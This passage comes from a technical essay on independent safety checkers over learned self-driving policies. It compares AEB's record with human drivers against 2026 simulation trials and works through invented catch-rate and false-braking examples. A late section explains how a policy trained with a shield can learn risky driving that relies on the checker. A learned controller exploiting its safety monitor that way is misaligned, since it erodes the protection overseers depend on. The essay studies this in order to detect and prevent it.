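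Waymo describes two kinds of check on its driverless cars. One is a set of independent collision-avoidance systems that scan the road and can slow or stop the car if the main system misses something. The other, described in December 2025, is an onboard validation layer that checks the paths the car's neural networks propose. This layer is like the verified routine in Sha's sorting example. It can reject a path that would hit a detected object, but it can't protect against an object the car hasn't detected, which is why separate sensing matters.

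The 91% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found is for the whole Waymo car. It could come from a very good primary controller with a checker that almost never acts, or from a weaker controller whose mistakes the checker often corrects. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how often each safety layer intervened, how many of those interventions prevented a crash, and how many were false.

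## Whether the record with human drivers carries over to learned driving policies

The argument for putting a checker like AEB over a learned policy has four steps:

1. AEB is much simpler than the driver it checks.
2. It roughly halves the crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle ahead, without any model of the driver's mind.
3. A learned policy, like a person, is a primary controller that nobody can verify.
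4. A similar checker should therefore cut a learned policy's crashes by a similar amount.

The first three claims are largely true, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. The 49% reduction is an average over the mistakes that human drivers make, and a learned policy makes different ones. In simulated trials from 2026, checkers cut the collisions or other failures of learned policies by 9% to 75%, and some of the checkers often braked needlessly.

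### Toyota's Guardian

Toyota turned this argument into a product plan. At the CES trade show in January 2019, Toyota said that its Guardian safety system would work with either a human driver or an automated driving system, whether Toyota's or another company's. It planned to fit Guardian as standard on the e-Palette, a vehicle for fleet operators, who could then choose any self-driving system and have Guardian as a "belt-and-suspender redundancy". Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the technology was due on the road in the early 2020s and that Toyota would offer it to other companies.

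Guardian was meant to do more than AEB, and could steer and accelerate as well as brake. Toyota Research Institute (2019) described it as nudging the driver back into a safe corridor instead of abruptly switching control from person to machine. Toyota re-created a three-car motorway crash that one of its test vehicles had recorded, and concluded that the best response would have been to accelerate away from the other cars, which a checker that can only brake cannot do.

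The announcement gave no crash figures for either kind of driver, and it is unclear how independent Guardian would have been of the system it checked. Toyota's *Gill A. Pratt Fellow*, a December 2019 statement, says Guardian can check a self-driving system "from another point of view", but also that Toyota was using the same underlying technologies for Guardian and for Chauffeur, its own self-driving system. According to Toyota Research Institute, one of the company's research cars ran both on the same sensors and software. If both systems misread a scene for the same reason, Guardian adds little protection.

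Hobbs and colleagues also reason from a human operator to a machine, starting with the F-16's ground-collision system and presenting the same approach as a near-term way to certify autonomous controllers. Their argument is stronger than Toyota's because it concerns a guarantee that the whole system stays safe whatever the primary controller does, provided the checker's output is always verifiably safe.

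### A guarantee carries over, but a percentage doesn't

Production AEB has no such guarantee, because it often brakes outside the safe set and nobody has proved that its perception works. The evidence for it is a crash record, which depends on who is driving. PARTS found a much smaller benefit for drivers aged 75 and over than for those under 25. If the benefit varies that much between groups of people, there is no reason to expect it to be 49% when a neural network is driving.

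AEB has no access to the driver's intentions, but its designers made assumptions about how people behave. Designers who delay braking assume that the driver may be about to steer, and those who include a warning assume that a driver who has looked away can look back and react. The 49% figure includes the effects of both the delay and the warning, so a designer who replaces the driver with software has to justify each again.

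### Why the catch rate belongs to the pair

Let *p* be the rate at which the primary controller makes errors that would cause a crash, and *c* the share of those errors that the checker catches. The crashes that remain are:

*p*(1 − *c*)

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call it an "illusory" solution to measure *c* once and reuse it for every new version of a policy, because *c* depends on which errors the controller makes.

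An invented example shows how much the mix of errors can matter. Suppose a checker catches 60% of errors in easy scenes, where its sensors can detect the obstacle clearly, and 10% in hard ones, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road. A human driver makes 80% of their errors in easy scenes, mostly by not looking, which doesn't affect the checker's radar. The checker catches 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%, of the human's errors. The learned policy never looks away, and makes 80% of its errors in hard scenes, so the same checker catches 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%, or 20%, of them. If each driver makes 2 errors per million miles and every uncaught error causes a crash, the person has 1 crash per million miles and the policy has 1.6.

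Training can even increase crashes while reducing the policy's total errors. Suppose an early version makes 1.6 errors per million miles in easy scenes and 0.4 in hard ones, and 1.0 crash per million miles remains with the checker. More training cuts the easy errors to 0.4 but raises the hard ones to 1.0. The policy now makes 30% fewer errors, but crashes rise to 1.06 per million miles. This happens only if training adds errors that the checker tends to miss. If training had only removed easy errors, both *c* and the number of crashes would have fallen.

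Terrosi and colleagues used a simulator to test whether more training of a driving network can make a checker less effective. They saved a neural network at several stages of training and had each version drive until it crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the same drives with a checker that had its own laser scanner and could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. They found that more training could make the checker less effective, and could make the car as a whole less safe even when the network on its own became safer. The networks were at an early stage of training and drove at up to 50 km/h, so the study shows that the effect is possible but not that it is common in good policies.

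*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this in a robot placing objects on a tray. Training raised the robot's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%, while a separate AI model, which did not change, judged whether each attempt had succeeded. For one type of failure, the share that the judge wrongly accepted rose from 31.1% to 50.0%. But such failures became so rare that the wrongly accepted ones fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts.

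### When the checker and the policy miss the same things

A checker that relies on the policy's own perception can't correct that perception's errors. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) describes an example from a simulated driving contest. Its learned planner builds an overhead map of the road and nearby vehicles from camera images alone. In most of its failures, the car left the road by a few tens of centimetres, rather than colliding with something, where the map still showed road. A safeguard that checked the plan against the map could therefore fix only a minority of the planner's failures.

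On 3,625 validation scenes, a set of simple safeguards that used this map cut at-fault collisions only from 11 to 10. Scenes with either a collision or a road exit fell from 103 to 90. The same safeguards did better on the contest's hidden test set, where the average distance between incidents rose from 0.83 to 1.96 km, so a checker can still help when the map is shared. But on the validation scenes, where the full system had 45 failures, most of the reduction came from retraining part of the planner to stay away from the road's edge.

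The natural response is to give the checker its own sensors and software. In the invented example, if separate sensors raised the catch rate in hard scenes from 10% to 50%, the checker would catch 52% of the policy's errors, about the same share as it catches of the human's errors.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) tested a separate checker in simulation. The researchers made a learned policy ignore a stationary obstacle in its lane, and the car hit the obstacle in all ten runs. When they added a checker that used a laser scanner and a simple, verifiable detection program, there were no collisions.

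The researchers put the fault only in the policy and assumed that the scanner worked, so the two systems could not fail together. The trial therefore shows how well a checker can work when its errors are independent of the policy's, but not how often that is the case. The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, at speeds low enough for the scanner to detect them in time.

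Separate sensors don't prevent every error that the policy and the checker could share. A camera and a laser scanner may both detect a pedestrian at the kerb, but the policy and the checker may both wrongly predict that the pedestrian will wait.

### What trials with learned policies have found

Three more simulation studies from 2026 measured failures with and without a checker. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) added automatic braking to a learned policy in 150 scenes. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put one safety layer over each of three planners, VAD, UniAD and DriveTransformer. The layer adjusts the planned path and rejects versions that come too close to the predicted positions of other road users. It also limits the car's speed using a forward radar that doesn't depend on the planner.

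Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, trained a second neural network to recognise states in which the original driving policy would eventually crash or leave the road but a different action could still bring the car back to safety. This network corrects the policy only in those states.

| Trial | Failures without checker | Failures with checker | Reduction |
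|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, basic safeguards | 11 | 10 | 9% |
| Hu and colleagues, VAD | 117 | 97 | 17% |
| Guan and Li | 244 | 140 | 43% |
| Hu and colleagues, UniAD | 17 | 9 | 47% |
| *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* | 35 | 12 | 66% |
| Hu and colleagues, DriveTransformer | 20 | 5 | 75% |

Guan and Li's 43% isn't comparable to AEB's 49%. Their figures include road exits as well as collisions, while the other rows count only collisions. Their checker can also steer and accelerate, and many of their scenarios were unusual or dangerous. In one, a vehicle entered from the side as the car slowed for a red light. The original policy kept slowing and collided with it, while the corrected policy avoided it by speeding up, which AEB cannot do.

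The three results from Hu and colleagues suggest that the same checker helps some policies more than others, but the evidence is weak because they tested VAD on 220 routes and the other two planners on only 11. The choice of routes or chance could explain much of the difference. A car can also avoid collisions by staying still. When the researchers removed the part of the safety layer that rewards progress, collisions on 36 routes fell from 10 to 2, but the number of completed routes also fell, from 22 to 15.

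The layer that limits speed and applies the brakes is the part of the design closest to AEB. With this layer, VAD had 3.18 collisions per kilometre instead of 4.98, or 36% fewer, and completed the same number of routes. The speed limit follows the safe-set formula, with a delay of 0.4 seconds, braking at 4 m/s² and a margin of 2 metres. At 20 metres from an obstacle, the limit is 38 km/h. Production AEB usually acts much later, so even this result doesn't show how well a production system would work with a learned policy.

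The *GatedVLA* results show why a count of at-fault collisions is not enough to evaluate the braking. Adding braking eliminated the at-fault collision in 26 of the 35 scenes that had one, but only nine of those 26 scenes ended with a full score. In 11 of the 26, another vehicle hit the car from behind. Braking also led to at-fault collisions in three of the 65 scenes where the policy had earned a full score without it.

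The 11 rear-end collisions may overstate the danger. Shu and colleagues, who used the same contest's simulator, describe vehicles that replay a recorded drive, so one following behind can't react when the car ahead stops. If the traffic in the *GatedVLA* scenes was also replayed, real drivers would have avoided some of these crashes.

A badly chosen threshold can make the car drive worse overall. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) tested a checker that made an emergency stop whenever the time to collision fell below 2 seconds. The policy's driving score, which combines progress with penalties for collisions and other violations, fell from 32.5 to 22.0 because the car kept stopping and restarting until it ran out of time. At 20 km/h, a car 2 seconds from an obstacle can stop by braking gently at 1.4 m/s², so an emergency stop is usually unnecessary.

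The same study tested another checker with two rules for taking over, neither of which triggered in 96 logged drives. The software around it also limited how far the policy could turn the wheel. With the ordinary policy, this limit rarely mattered, and the score rose by 0.7 points. When the researchers gave the policy better descriptions of the traffic, it improved, steering around hazards earlier and more sharply. The same limit then became harmful because it cut those manoeuvres short, and the score fell by 4.7 points.

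### Why a safer driver gains less

False braking matters more as the driver improves. Suppose a human driver would have 2 crashes per million miles without a checker, and the checker prevents half of them. If its false braking causes 0.05 crashes per million miles, the net reduction is 0.95 crashes per million miles. A driver 20 times as safe would have 0.1 crashes over the same distance. If the checker still prevents half of those and its false braking still causes 0.05, there is no net reduction.

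| Crashes without the checker | Prevented | Caused by false braking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 | −0.025 |

These figures are invented, because the public record gives no rate for crashes that false braking causes. If *f* is that rate, the net gain is *pc* − *f*, which reaches zero when *p* = *f*/*c*, so the gain disappears sooner when the catch rate is lower. If the checker catches only 20% of a learned policy's errors, as in the earlier example, the benefit vanishes once the policy is eight times as safe as the human driver. But if crashes from false braking do half as much harm as the ones the checker prevents, a checker that catches 50% is worthwhile until the policy is 40 times as safe as the human driver.

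The rate of false braking may also change with the driver. A bridge produces the same radar return whoever is driving, but a policy that keeps long gaps will give the checker fewer close approaches to misjudge. Terrosi and colleagues mention the opposite risk, that a policy might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that make the checker brake.

In Guan and Li's trial, about 30% of the scenarios in which the checker intervened would have ended safely without it. The checker intervened in 83% of the 244 scenarios that the original policy failed (about 202) and in 5.8% of the 1,464 that the policy handled safely (about 85). If only one scenario in 10,000 were unsafe, the same rates would produce about 700 needless interventions for each useful one. Ordinary driving would probably trigger fewer, and those in the trial were mostly brief corrections rather than emergency stops.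 Even so, 13 scenarios that had been safe became unsafe with the checker.

One reply is to raise the threshold as the policy improves. In the earlier example, danger scores average 0 for harmless approaches and 3 for real emergencies. Suppose a threshold of 2 is best for a human driver. If a learned policy has 20 times fewer emergencies and everything else stays the same, the best threshold rises to about 3. False braking falls from 2.3% of harmless approaches to 0.13%, but the checker catches 50% of emergencies instead of 84%.

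A well-chosen threshold therefore keeps the checker from doing net harm, since the designer can always set it so high that the checker never brakes. The benefit still shrinks, but better sensing can recover part of the loss. If a new sensor raises the average emergency score to 4, the best threshold for the safer policy is about 3.1, which catches 81% of emergencies and brakes in 0.09% of harmless approaches.

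In theory, a perfect checker would never interfere with a good enough policy. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved this in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* for a design in which a second controller keeps a safe plan ready at every step. The primary controller stays in charge throughout if each of its commands leaves the system able to recover, the second controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision logic accepts every safe plan.

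Real checkers fall short of these conditions. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that verification often produces a safe set that is smaller than necessary, which causes needless switches to the backup. Their system tests the states that triggered a switch and adds them to the safe set if it can prove that the backup would have maintained safety. This removes false alarms caused by an overly small safe set, but not those caused by perception errors, such as detecting a shadow as an obstacle.

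Developers can measure false alarms before a checker controls the brakes. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) describes a system that ran in "shadow mode" for its first 10 million km, only recording when it would have braked. Experts then classified every event as correct or false. If such a test found no false alarms in 10 million km, the rate would probably be below one per 3.3 million km. A developer would need to repeat the test with the learned policy driving, because a different driver produces different close approaches.

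### With nobody to override false braking

Drivers often cut false braking short by pressing the accelerator. If AEB brakes fully at 100 km/h and the driver overrides it after one second, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react loses about 14 metres of the gap, compared with 42 metres if the car brakes to a standstill. The override can prevent a crash. A partially automated car still has a person at the wheel who can override the braking, but a driverless car has no one to do so.

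Removing the human driver also removes harmful overrides, such as flooring the accelerator by mistake. But letting the learned policy override the braking would defeat the purpose of the checker, because a policy that has failed to detect an obstacle will treat the braking as a false alarm and cancel it.

Bansal and colleagues propose a limited alternative. When a plan fails the safety check, the checker sends the policy the obstacle's location and requests another plan, much as a collision warning prompts a human driver to react. The car follows the new plan if it passes, and otherwise the checker brakes. The policy can propose a way around the obstacle, but it can't correct the checker if the obstacle isn't there. In a simulation with a planner that could accept the checker's messages, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. The end-to-end policy in their main trials could not receive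 these messages.

A checker can also brake less often if it has more information about the road. In another of their trials, the obstacle stood close to the car's lane but not in it. The basic checker often stopped the car for the obstacle, and the car finished only one run in ten. When the checker also used the policy's estimate of the lane boundaries, it usually eased off the accelerator instead, and the car finished seven runs in ten.

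The checker then depends on part of the system it is meant to check. Bansal and colleagues proved that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds as long as the lane estimate is correct. They argue that neither design's guarantee covers a car that misjudges its lane. However, the basic checker would brake for an obstacle in the car's path even if the lane estimate was wrong, while the better-informed one might only slow down a little.

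A car that has stopped safely also has to start again. Shu and colleagues let a stationary car creep forward up to 3.5 metres if a separate detector found at least 8 metres of clear road. This halved the number of scenes in which a following vehicle hit the car.

### Policies that learn to rely on the checker

A policy trained with a checker active may learn to take risks that the checker usually corrects. This could happen in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers sometimes use a checker, called a shield, to keep the system safe during such training.

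Suppose a policy earns 1 point for the time it saves by driving very close to another car, and loses 1,000 points for a crash. Without a checker, one close approach in 100 ends in a crash. The expected penalty is 10 points, so the policy learns to keep its distance. If a checker prevents 95% of those crashes, the expected penalty falls to 0.5 points and the policy learns to drive close. It then crashes once in every 2,000 close approaches, when without the checker it would have avoided these crashes. The developer can prevent this by also penalising each intervention by more than about 53 points.

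People may also take more risks when they trust a safety system, but most drivers go years without an AEB intervention. A policy can experience thousands of interventions in a simulator and adapt to exactly when the checker acts. Both Hu and colleagues and Guan and Li kept their original policies fixed, so their trials could not reveal this adaptation.

Interventions can also help improve a policy, because each one marks a situation that the policy may have handled badly. Shu and colleagues trained part of their planner on 11,114 simulated drives by their own system, which included states that a careful human driver would never have reached. This training and a new penalty for passing close to other road users together cut the number of scenes with a collision or road exit from 58 to 45.

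Training a policy only on its failures can make the rest of its driving worse. Guan and Li retrained a whole policy on scenarios it had failed and compared the result with their selective corrections. Retraining fixed 45.5% of the unsafe test scenarios, and the selective corrections fixed 48.0%. But the retrained policy also failed 593 of the 1,464 scenarios that the original had handled safely, compared with 13 for the selective corrections.

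Developers can detect a policy's reliance on the checker by testing each new version with the checker switched off, as Terrosi and colleagues did. If a new version crashes more often than the previous one with the checker off, but equally often with it on, the policy has begun to depend on the checker.
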